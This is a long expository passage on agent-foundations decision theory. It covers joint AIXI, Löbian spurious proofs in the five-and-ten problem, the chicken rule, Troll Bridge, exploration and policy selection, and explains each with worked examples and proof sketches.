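This lack of feedback can also affect agents outside their worlds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI, meaning starting beliefs under which departing from some chosen policy very probably leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the construction in more detail. For each environment in AIXI's hypothesis class, it puts much more weight on a second environment that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy, and gives no reward after that. While the agent follows the policy, both environments predict the same observations, so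 Bayes's rule never changes their relative weights. The agent departs from the policy only if it expects very little reward from following it.

Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates because an agent that acts on its estimates tends to try the actions it overvalues. If it wrongly expected $1,000 from the ten, the agent would take the ten, receive $10 and revise its belief. It may never try an action it undervalues. An obvious response is to make the agent try every action occasionally, though forced exploration has its own difficulties.

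### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions. In ordinary AIXI, actions are inputs, and each hypothesis describes which percepts (observations and rewards) would follow them. Joint AIXI treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence. It predicts this sequence with the universal distribution, a mixture of all the hypotheses in a very broad computable class, with more weight on simpler ones.

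Joint AIXI evaluates an action by conditioning on it. Hypotheses that gave the action a higher probability gain weight, so the action is evidence about the rest of the world, much as in evidential decision theory. The universal distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so joint AIXI never divides by zero. Earlier writers usually assumed, without proof, that an agent like this would fail.

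Wyeth and Hutter test it in about the simplest possible environment, where each action is a 0 or a 1 and the percept copies it. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's model gives the correct percepts so far a probability that tends to zero. The model therefore never settles on the rule that the percept copies the action. Ordinary AIXI's model always gives the correct percepts at least some fixed positive probability, because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment. So joint AIXI's model does not dominate the ordinary one, meaning there is no positive constant c such that it always assigns at least c times the probability that the ordinary model does. The proof adapts a theorem from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before.

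Wyeth and Hutter get a much better result by rescaling the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less, because some of the programs behind the distribution may stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment within AIXI's hypothesis class, the rescaled probability of the percept that actually comes next approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves a corresponding result for chance patterns, but only for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

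In their negative result, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, because joint AIXI's real choices don't come from the distribution it uses to predict them. A real joint AIXI might never produce the adversary's sequence, which no program can compute, so they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Their positive result covers only percepts that follow actions the agent takes. It doesn't constrain what joint AIXI expects from an action it never takes, so the agent's conditional value for the ten could stay at −89 forever.

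*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related model in which an agent has beliefs over whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour. It assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every history has positive probability, so that the conditional probabilities are defined. One way to satisfy this is to include a universe in which everything, including the agent's actions, is uniformly random. If all the other universes give taking the ten a probability of zero, then conditional on taking it, the agent must be certain that it is in the random universe, however small the weight it had given that universe. It therefore values the ten at the average reward in a random universe. The model's convergence theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers only the histories that the true universe produces.

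One way to avoid this is to stop treating the action as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions a causal version in which the agent updates its beliefs about universes only on percepts. The random universe would then keep its weight of one in a million while the agent considered the ten. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, also separates uncertainty about its own action from its beliefs about its surroundings. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as uncertain even of its own strategy when it chooses a move, and notes that one way of defining its action values makes it a causal decision theorist that looks one step ahead.

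But each universe must then specify what would happen after every action, including the ones it rules out. If a universe is a deterministic program that contains A(), and A() returns 5, nothing in the program directly specifies what would happen if A() returned 10. The causal version avoids the cosmic-ray mistake only if we supply the missing answer, which is a logical counterfactual.

### Stopping before the output is known

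A defender of the four-premise argument can reply that a bounded agent need not work out its own action before it chooses. In the table of fault worlds, an agent that compares the options while it still assigns a probability of 0.2 to taking the ten will value the ten at almost exactly 10 and take it. Garrabrant and colleagues offer some support for this. Until the deductive process refutes a sentence, a logical inductor's beliefs have to allow for the sentence being true, and those beliefs are probably reasonable if the refutation takes a long time, though they have no theorem showing this.

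This is a good reply to the claim that an embedded agent must always divide by zero, but it needs a rule for when to stop. The agent can't stop immediately, because it may not yet have worked out that U() returns $10 if it takes the ten. It has to think enough about U() without thinking too much about A(), but U() contains A(). If the world also contains a copy of the agent, working out what the copy will do means working out what the agent will do.

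The agent may not stay uncertain about its action even if it refuses to run the last part of its program. If the agent has always taken the five in earlier rounds, a logical inductor can become nearly sure of the agent's choice without finishing the computation. To stay uncertain, the agent would then have to disregard its experience as well as limit its computation.

The agent could instead stop before the probability of any option falls below some threshold. With the payoffs in the table, the ten looks better than the five only while the total probability of taking it is more than 22 times the probability of taking it through a fault. A threshold of one in a thousand is safe if the probability of such faults is one in a million, but not if it is one in a hundred. To set the threshold, we have to know which worlds are misleading and how likely they are. Stopping while the conditional values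 are still sensible has the same defect, since it requires an independent standard of what is sensible.

Thinking for longer can also improve the answer, as a modified version of Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem shows. An agent that trades on the stock market gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its code finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains all this in the message but doesn't reveal which case holds.

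Conditional on paying, there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million. Conditional on refusing, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An agent that conditions on its action therefore pays, although the payment can't affect whether there is a scandal. An agent that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that always refuses loses $0.6 million. The agent makes this mistake if it stops reasoning while it is still unsure what its code will do.

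Now suppose there is a tiny chance that a harmless fault reverses the agent's decision after the researcher has made the prediction, and that the agent has worked out that its code refuses. When the message arrives, the agent knows that the scandal is almost certainly real. It could pay only through a fault, and would then lose both the $100 million and the $150 million. Paying is worth −$250 million and refusing about −$150 million, so it refuses. Conditioning on a fault gives the right answer here because the fault changes the payment without changing the prediction. The agent does well in this problem if it continues reasoning and badly if it stops early, which is the reverse of the problem with the five and the ten, so it can't use the amount of uncertainty it has left to decide when to stop.

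## Proofs and predictions that make themselves true

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can go wrong even if it starts out knowing nothing about its own action. It may find a proof that taking the ten brings nothing, take the five because of that proof, and so make the proof's conclusion true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this possible.

### Löb's theorem

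Let S be any sentence of arithmetic, and let "provable" mean provable in Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves the sentence "if S is provable, then S" only when it also proves S. We accept the sentence for every S, though, because we believe that arithmetic proves only truths. For example, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic proved this, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

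The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a program can refer to its own code by quining. L is the sentence "if L is provable, then S". Assume that arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S". It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, since that is what L says.
2. Arithmetic can check any proof, so "L is provable" is provable too.
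3. S is therefore provable and, by the assumption, true.
4. So if L is provable, then S. This is L itself, which we have now proved.
5. L is therefore provable, and S follows from step 4.

### A proof that the ten brings nothing

Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to an agent in the five-and-ten problem, where U() returns whatever A() returns. The agent has this code:

```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
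        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y",
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

This looks like a sensible rule. The agent takes the five only if it has proved that the five is better, and we would expect it to find no such proof. But let F be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Arithmetic can reason about F as follows:

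1. Suppose F is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of F, as long as it searches for long enough.
3. In F, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
4. U() then returns 5 too, so the first half of F is true.
5. A() does not return 10, so the second half of F has a false "if" part and is also true.
6. So if F is provable, F is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, F is provable.

The agent therefore finds a proof of F and takes the five. (The search is finite, so a complete argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

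The agent doesn't have to know or even suspect at the start that it will take the five. Step 1 supposes only that a certain sentence has a proof, and the agent's action first appears in step 3, as a result of the agent's reasoning about that action.

More thought would not correct the mistake, because F is true and the agent's logic is faultless. The agent can also prove the sentence we wanted, in which taking the ten yields 10, just by reading the code of U(). But x is less than y in that sentence, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

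Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because the agent takes the ten by default and only a proof that the five is better can change its action. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs and takes whichever action has the higher payoff in that proof. If this agent checks short proofs first, it takes the ten, since the correct payoffs follow from a few lines of code. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If we replace U() with a complicated program that provably behaves the same way, the shortest proof may be spurious.

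In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out when an agent of this general kind goes wrong. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest payoff. Suppose it checks 0 first for the ten. If arithmetic proves that the agent takes the five, it also proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", so the agent keeps 0 and never checks 10. The agent can use this fact in a Löbian argument only if it knows its own search order.

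If an agent choosing between the two bills breaks ties in favor of the ten, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that it takes the five exactly when the first payoff it checks for the ten is less than both 5 and the first payoff it checks for the five. So the agent takes the five if it first checks 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, but it takes the ten if it first checks 0 for both.

Uncertainty about the situation doesn't prevent the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent which is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. F is about the programs A() and U(), and its proof doesn't depend on how likely U() is to describe the real world. Suppose that the other 5% of the agent's probability goes to a second world, which has the same payoffs but which the agent evaluates correctly. If the agent relies on F for U(), it values

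- the five at 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 5;
- the ten at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

The agent therefore takes the five, F is true, and the Löbian argument still works. With these payoffs, the same happens whenever the agent is more than 50% sure that it faces U(). To block the argument, we have to change how the agent responds to proofs about itself.

### The chicken rule

Slepnev reported a repair by Nesov called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether arithmetic proves that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately.

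Suppose arithmetic proved that A() does not return 10. The agent's rule would then make it return 10, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists. The rule prevents such a proof just by being in the agent's code, and the agent never has to act on it.

The chicken rule blocks the proof of F at the step from "F is provable" to "F is true". The code of U() shows that if A() returns 10, U() returns 10. According to F, if A() returns 10, U() returns 0. Together, these statements imply that A() does not return 10. If F were provable, the agent could therefore prove that A() does not return 10, so the rule would make it take the ten, and F would be false. The agent can prove only the correct payoffs, so it takes the ten.

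An agent can get the same protection by checking the best possible payoff first for every action. If arithmetic proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would credit that action with the best payoff. Benson-Tilsen shows that when we know only which actions and payoffs are possible, no other search order guarantees the best result for his agents. Soares and Fallenstein use his result to explain why their procedure chooses well for itself, though not always for const Low.

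To apply the rule in full, an agent needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether a sentence has any proof. Benson-Tilsen also dislikes that the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and he doesn't know whether it would delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious version would have the agent take any action it assigns probability zero, but he warns that in one framework this may only give such actions an infinitesimal probability, one that is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

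Another difficulty is that we can prove more about the agent than it can prove about itself. Our argument for the rule assumed that arithmetic proves only truths. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't prove this, since it can't even prove that arithmetic is consistent. So it can't rule out that it will one day take an action because it has proved that it won't.

### Short proofs and genuine consequences

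Another way to separate sensible conditionals from silly ones is to compare the lengths of their proofs. To prove "if A() = 5, then U() = 5", we only need to read the code of U(). The obvious way to prove "if A() = 5, then U() = 0" is to run A() and show that it doesn't return 5, which may take a very long proof. Garrabrant discussed an informal conjecture based on this difference. Roughly, if "if X, then Y" has a much shorter proof than "if X, then not Y", then Y is a genuine counterfactual consequence of X.

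Sam Eisenstat, another researcher in agent foundations, refutes the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. His example uses these two programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if Peano arithmetic is consistent, return 10
        otherwise, return 0
    otherwise, return 5

A():
    if Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", return 1
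    otherwise, return 2
```

If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, action 1 would seem to bring 10. But arithmetic proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". To see why, suppose that A() returns 1 and U() does not return 0:

1. By the code of U(), arithmetic is consistent.
2. By the code of A(), arithmetic proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
3. Arithmetic can confirm that this proof exists, so it also proves that A() returns 1, and therefore that U() returns 10.
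4. Arithmetic therefore proves everything we supposed. Adding our supposition to arithmetic as an axiom gives a theory that proves nothing new, so that theory is consistent too.
5. We have now used this enlarged theory to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent.

The supposition therefore contradicts arithmetic, so arithmetic proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". It doesn't prove the opposite, "if A() = 1, then U() is not 0". Arithmetic can't rule out that it is inconsistent, in which case the agent's search would succeed trivially and the agent would take action 1 and get 0.

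So of the two conditionals, only the misleading one has a proof. The conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat argues that we should trust our intuition that this is wrong, because the proof runs causally backwards. In step 2, we infer from the agent's action that the search succeeded, even though the search causes the action. The inference is valid, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if A() returned 1. In a causal graph, we would first cut the links between the action and its causes. Eisenstat says we don't yet have a good equivalent for logic.

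The example also works if we limit the agent to proofs of at most n symbols. The misleading conditional then has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. The conditional "if A() = 1, then U() = 10" can also be proved in arithmetic, by tracing the agent's computation to show that it returns 2, which makes A() = 1 false. But every such proof is much longer than the proof of the misleading conditional. It must have more than n symbols, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

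*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture with a different measure of distance between statements, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. *Counterfactual Induction* nonetheless builds counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction. This variant gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but Eisenstat's example shows that a well-defined answer can still be wrong.

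### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat also found the results that Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*, a post built around a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through a stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. The payoffs are

- −10 if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction;
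- 10 if the agent crosses and arithmetic is consistent;
- 0 if the agent does not cross.

The agent looks for proofs of what each action brings and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it finds no proof, it doesn't cross. Agents of this kind avoid the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Arithmetic can reason as follows:

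1. Suppose T is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that not crossing brings 0, so it must have crossed because it proved that crossing brings 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, which means it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. Arithmetic can also confirm that the agent found the proof it acted on, so it proves that the agent does cross. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
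5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if T is provable, T is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, T is provable.

The agent proves T and stays off the bridge. Demski applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, and a commenter objected that this is not valid in general. The version here avoids the objection because that supposition ends at step 5, before the proof uses Löb's theorem.

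Demski criticises this agent's reasoning because the agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure what would happen. He doesn't criticise it for staying off the bridge. It acts only on proof, and it can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

The argument depends on details of the agent's code. The commenter who questioned the use of Löb's theorem also pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof. Demski replies that we can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default.

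### An agent that can weigh the risk

An agent with probabilities ought to do better, since it can accept a small risk for a large gain. Suppose it gives its logic a 1% chance of failing. If the troll blows up the bridge only in that case, crossing seems to be worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8,

which is much better than 0. With these payoffs, crossing would be worth the risk as long as the chance of failure was below 50%.

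Demski gives the agent a probability distribution that respects logic, so that provable sentences have probability 1 and refutable ones have probability 0. The agent then follows these rules in order:

- if P(cross) = 0, cross;
- if P(not cross) = 0, don't cross;
- otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and don't cross if there is a tie.

The first two rules, a version of the chicken rule, ensure that the agent never compares its options while one of them has probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If the agent's logic is consistent and the agent gives nonzero probability to everything it can't refute, it never crosses for that reason, but it can't prove this.

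Let T again be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument is now shorter:

1. Suppose T is provable. The agent then gives T probability 1, so if P(cross) is above zero, its expected utility conditional on crossing is −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, since 0 is more than −10. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
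4. So if T is provable, T is true. By Löb's theorem, T is provable.

The agent assigns crossing an expected utility of −10, so it doesn't cross. The size of the loss makes almost no difference. If the explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid it.

Conditional probability behaves like the material conditional in step 1. For any sentences A and B,

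P(not B given A) = (1 − P(if A then B)) / P(A),

where "if A then B" is the material conditional. When the agent is uncertain about the material conditional, the two can differ widely, as they did in the earlier five-and-ten calculation. But once an agent has proved a material conditional, the top of the fraction is zero. The conditional probability of B given A is then 1 for every positive value of P(A), whether the proof describes what A would bring about or reasons backwards from A to its causes.

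This also explains how the agent can be certain that crossing would cause an explosion while thinking its logic is probably sound. If it gives the first rule a 1% chance of taking effect, T limits its probability of crossing to 1%, and all of that probability lies in cases where the rule takes effect. Those cases resemble the worlds in which a cosmic ray makes the agent take the ten, except that they account for all of the probability of crossing.

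Logical uncertainty alone is therefore not enough in this problem. The agent can be uncertain about its action and its own logic, with a defined expected utility for each option, and still be certain of the wrong result for one of them. The first three premises of the four-premise argument are true here, but the fourth is false.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", because a hidden fault would cause both the crossing and the bad result. Eells's defence, which would have the agent check for the fault before choosing, doesn't help. The agent can check by finding out whether P(cross) is zero, but T implies that it crosses only if P(cross) is zero. If the agent learns that P(cross) was above zero, it can deduce that it won't cross, and its expected utility conditional on crossing becomes undefined again.

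### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to an agent that treats whatever it proves as certain, ranks its options by conditioning, and uses some version of the chicken rule. It also requires a troll that responds to the agent's reasons for crossing, not just to the crossing. Few real environments are like this. Demski does not claim that such cases are common, and uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals.

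An agent that doesn't reason logically may avoid this problem. A reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of actions from past rewards, can cross if its starting estimate for crossing is high enough, even though the troll punishes random crossings. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a 2021 post, Demski suggests asking whether a version of the problem makes crossing impossible or only dependent on the agent's starting beliefs. He counts only the first kind as a real Troll Bridge.

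The argument is less secure for bounded agents. Demski says an agent can fail without being logically omniscient, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds the proof of T. A commenter objects that a bounded agent might cross before it finds the proof. If we replace "provable" with "provable by the agent's limited search", the ordinary version of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski answers that a bounded version can work with further assumptions, but concedes that a limited search won't always find the right proof.

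Demski also claims that an agent that uses logical induction and sometimes acts at random will eventually fail when it faces a series of Troll Bridge problems. It may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then notice the Löbian argument and stop crossing. If this is right, good logical uncertainty and a long record of safe crossings are not enough, even together, to keep an agent crossing. But Demski leaves out the proof, so this claim has less support than the result for a logically omniscient agent.

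Finally, saying that the agent makes a mistake assumes that it would have got 10 by crossing, which is itself a logical counterfactual. We can support this assumption by asking which program a programmer would write. A program that always crossed would get 10 in the original problem if arithmetic is consistent. It would also get 10 from the second troll, because it has no rule about P(cross) for the troll to punish. But, as with the copy and the prime number, the agent can't use this test when reasoning about its own choice.

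### Is the agent wrong to stay off the bridge?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* defends the agent's reasoning in ordinary words. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent, which means its logic is inconsistent and the bridge will explode. This is a good defence of the agent that acts only on proof, and Demski partly accepts it. It is less convincing for the agent that uses probabilities, which can cross as a calculated risk. That agent's only reason to think crossing is bad is that only a fault would make it cross, and it believes this only because it already thinks crossing is bad.

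Demski compares this to a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move would fail. Demski concedes that a player with independent evidence that they are playing badly that day should be careful with such moves. He objects only to circular reasoning, where the player thinks the move is bad because they would play badly after it, and expects to play badly only because they think the move is bad.

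Another commenter says the agent's conclusion is right for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. While the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agrees. This seems to me the best diagnosis, because it explains why T can be a theorem and the agent still shouldn't base its decision on it. The observer learns that the agent has crossed, while the agent needs to suppose that it crosses, and conditioning doesn't distinguish the two.

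A related criticism is that the agent treats the consistency of arithmetic as something it could change by crossing. Demski thinks the dispute over the proof-based agent depends almost entirely on whether this is unreasonable. Some defenders of proof-based agents say it isn't. One commenter, who isn't sure the defence works, suggests that if the agent's code implies it won't do something, it would make arithmetic inconsistent by doing it, just as a ball would by stopping and rolling on at the same time. Demski doesn't find this absurd in itself, but he objects that the agent in effect expects an explosion because it expects one, and that agents who reason this way do badly. The criticism also doesn't cover every version of the problem, because when the troll punishes crossing by default, the agent can reach the same conclusion without treating consistency as something it controls.

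We could instead reject the inference from T to the value of crossing. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski favours an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to. If it had crossed many similar bridges safely, it would expect 10 from crossing even if it proved T. Such an agent would cross, so T would be false and sound logic would not prove it. The agent would therefore never have a proof of T that conflicts with its expectations. Demski acknowledges in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he has not yet constructed a concrete solution of this kind.

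A commenter suggests that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop almost at once, when its beliefs are still too poor to act on. An agent that returned to its earlier beliefs would need some record of what to avoid, or it would follow the same reasoning again. But it could learn from that record what it was trying to forget.

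We also can't just remove the chicken rule, because the agent would then be vulnerable to spurious proofs like the one for F. Demski considers such proofs much more common than Troll Bridge. He thinks we may need a full account of logical counterfactuals to reject them without the rule, but that Troll Bridge may also be too hard, and we may have to accept agents that fail it.

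## Proposed repairs and what each adds to uncertainty

### Trying every action

A logical inductor can stay permanently wrong about an action that the agent never takes. Garrabrant constructed an extreme case in which an agent repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem and ranks the bills by a logical inductor's conditional expectations. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on making the ten look worthless. The agent therefore takes the five every round, so the trader's bets about the ten never settle and the trader loses nothing. The market still satisfies the logical induction criterion.

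The usual repair is exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε. Garrabrant's version doesn't even need a source of randomness:

```
A_n():
    if P_n(A_n() = 5) < ε, return 5
    if P_n(A_n() = 10) < ε, return 10
    otherwise, return the bill with the higher conditional expected utility
```

The first two lines adapt the chicken rule to probabilities. Suppose ε is 1% and the agent prefers the five. If the market priced "A_n() = 10" below one cent over some recognisable set of rounds, the agent would take the ten in all of them, and traders could get rich by buying. So the price stays near one cent, and the agent takes the ten about once in a hundred rounds, at times no efficient trader can predict. The misleading trader now loses money whenever the agent takes the ten. In the long run, the agent learns what the ten pays and takes it in all but about 1%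 of rounds.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. First, if it could prove that it wouldn't take an action, the problems with refuted actions would return. Second, it could treat rounds without exploration as a separate case. For example, an agent that explored in every hundredth round might learn that taking the ten pays $10 in those rounds but still believe that it pays nothing in the others.

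Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent forced to explore will eventually press a button that destroys the world. He prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. But he expects such an agent to learn reliably only if it is already fairly confident that its options contain no traps, so an agent that wrongly thinks the ten is dangerous may never discover its mistake.

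Exploration can also mislead an agent about what would happen if it took an action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole habitually. Since the agent learns about theft only from the random cases, it overestimates what it would gain by stealing regularly.

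A numerical version, also due to Garrabrant, shows how much the agent can lose this way. The agent gets the value of the bill it takes plus 100 times the market's probability that it takes the five. With ε at 1%, an agent that normally takes the five gets 5 + 99 = 104 in a normal round, and one that normally takes the ten gets 10 + 1 = 11. The agent should therefore make a habit of taking the five. But exploring doesn't change the market's probability, because the market can't predict when the agent will explore. Whatever its habit, the agent finds that taking the ten in a particular round brings 5 more than taking the five, so it learns to take the ten and ends up with 11.

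Unlike uncertainty, exploration gives the agent experience of actions taken for no particular reason. That is enough when the environment responds only to the action, but not when it also responds to the agent's disposition to act. The "grain of uncertainty" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) resembles exploration but supplies less, because it adds randomness to the agent's beliefs without making the agent try anything.

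### Exploring where others can see it

One response is to let others predict the agent's exploration. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, by LessWrong contributor Nisan, proposes this using Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The closed box contains $1,000,000 times the predictor's probability that the agent will take only that box, and the other box contains $1,000. Suppose the agent normally takes one box. If it sometimes takes both at random, it gets about $1,001,000 when it does, and learns to take both. In Nisan's version, the agent decides on an early day k whether to explore, so that the predictor can work out the decision too. An exploring agent that takes both boxes then gets only about $1,000, the same as a habitual two-boxer.

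The agent now uses its day-k beliefs to evaluate actions it is unlikely to take, and those beliefs are out of date about everything else. Nisan adds a bonus of $1,000,000 for taking both boxes when a certain bit is 1. The predictor thinks the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the agent can work it out. The agent should take both boxes only if the bit is 1, so a predictor that understands this gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5. If the bit is 0, taking one box is worth $500,000. Taking both should be worth $1,000, but the agent's day-k beliefs still include half the bonus, so it values taking both at $501,000.

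Nisan tries to combine the old ignorance about the action with the new knowledge about the bit. On day n, the probability of B if the agent takes action a is

the sum, over all values y, of P_k(B given a and Y = y) × P_n(Y = y),

where every probability is also conditional on exploring. Y is a variable that carries as much of the newer information as possible but is independent of the action. If Y is the bit, the estimate for taking both boxes falls to $1,000, as it should. The name comes from differential privacy, a method of releasing statistics while revealing very little about any one person. Here, the agent has to keep information about its own action out of Y.

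Nisan later added a notice that the article has "major flaws". The theorem and the examples work only if the measure for choosing Y is changed to how much Y reveals about the newer facts overall, instead of how much it reveals once the action is known. The results also depend heavily on which facts are used, and including plenty of them is not enough.

This second flaw doesn't depend on the details of the proposal. In another of Nisan's examples, I guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. If I had guessed tails, it would surely still have landed tails. But we could also define a variable that records whether my guess and the coin differ. They do, and holding that variable fixed implies that the coin would have landed heads if I had guessed tails. We reject this answer because we know guesses don't affect coins. Probabilities for the guess and the coin don't determine which variable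 to hold fixed.

In Nisan's replacement for the flawed proposal, the agent chooses among such ways of holding things fixed by picking the one it would expect to do best with before observing anything. Nisan proves that this agent gets the highest possible utility in a restricted family of problems, but says that it would refuse to cross in Troll Bridge and would not pay in counterfactual mugging.

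### Choosing a policy before knowing too much

An agent can sometimes gain by choosing as if it did not yet know something. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see Alice but is good at reasoning about her.

If Alice draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses only 25 cents. Alice can keep her high cards secret only by hiding her low cards too, even though showing a low card looks better once she has seen it.

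Updateless decision theory gets this right by choosing the policy that looked best beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant object that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes, so its earlier self may not know enough to decide for it. Logical uncertainty makes this worse, because an agent that had never worked anything out would know nothing useful about what its policies do.

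In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed a compromise that uses one logical inductor at two times. To act in round n, the agent first consults the market's prices from a much earlier day f(n), such as log₂ n, which is about day 20 for round 1,000,000. It uses these prices to choose a policy, a program that takes the later prices P_n as input and returns an action. The day-20 market may not yet trade sentences about a number as large as n, so the agent estimates how well each policy does in an unspecified round x for which f(x) = f(n). It also explores among policies. The agent uses its early beliefs only to decide how to use its later ones, so it can still benefit from everything it has learned since.

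According to Demski, this solves many of the standard problems in the long run:

- In the five-and-ten problem, exploration gives the agent accurate beliefs about policies that take the ten.
- In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, such as a digit of pi, the agent pays if the digit is too hard for the early market to compute.
- In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent takes one box if it chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the choice.
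- In a close relative of the blackmail problem with the stock-market scandal, it refuses to pay, because no policy changes the probability of the scandal.

The last result is striking because an agent that conditions on its action pays in that problem if it is uncertain what it will do. The policy-selection agent also conditions, but on its whole policy and before it receives the demand. At that point, choosing a policy of paying isn't evidence about the scandal. The agent learns only that it will receive the demand more often.

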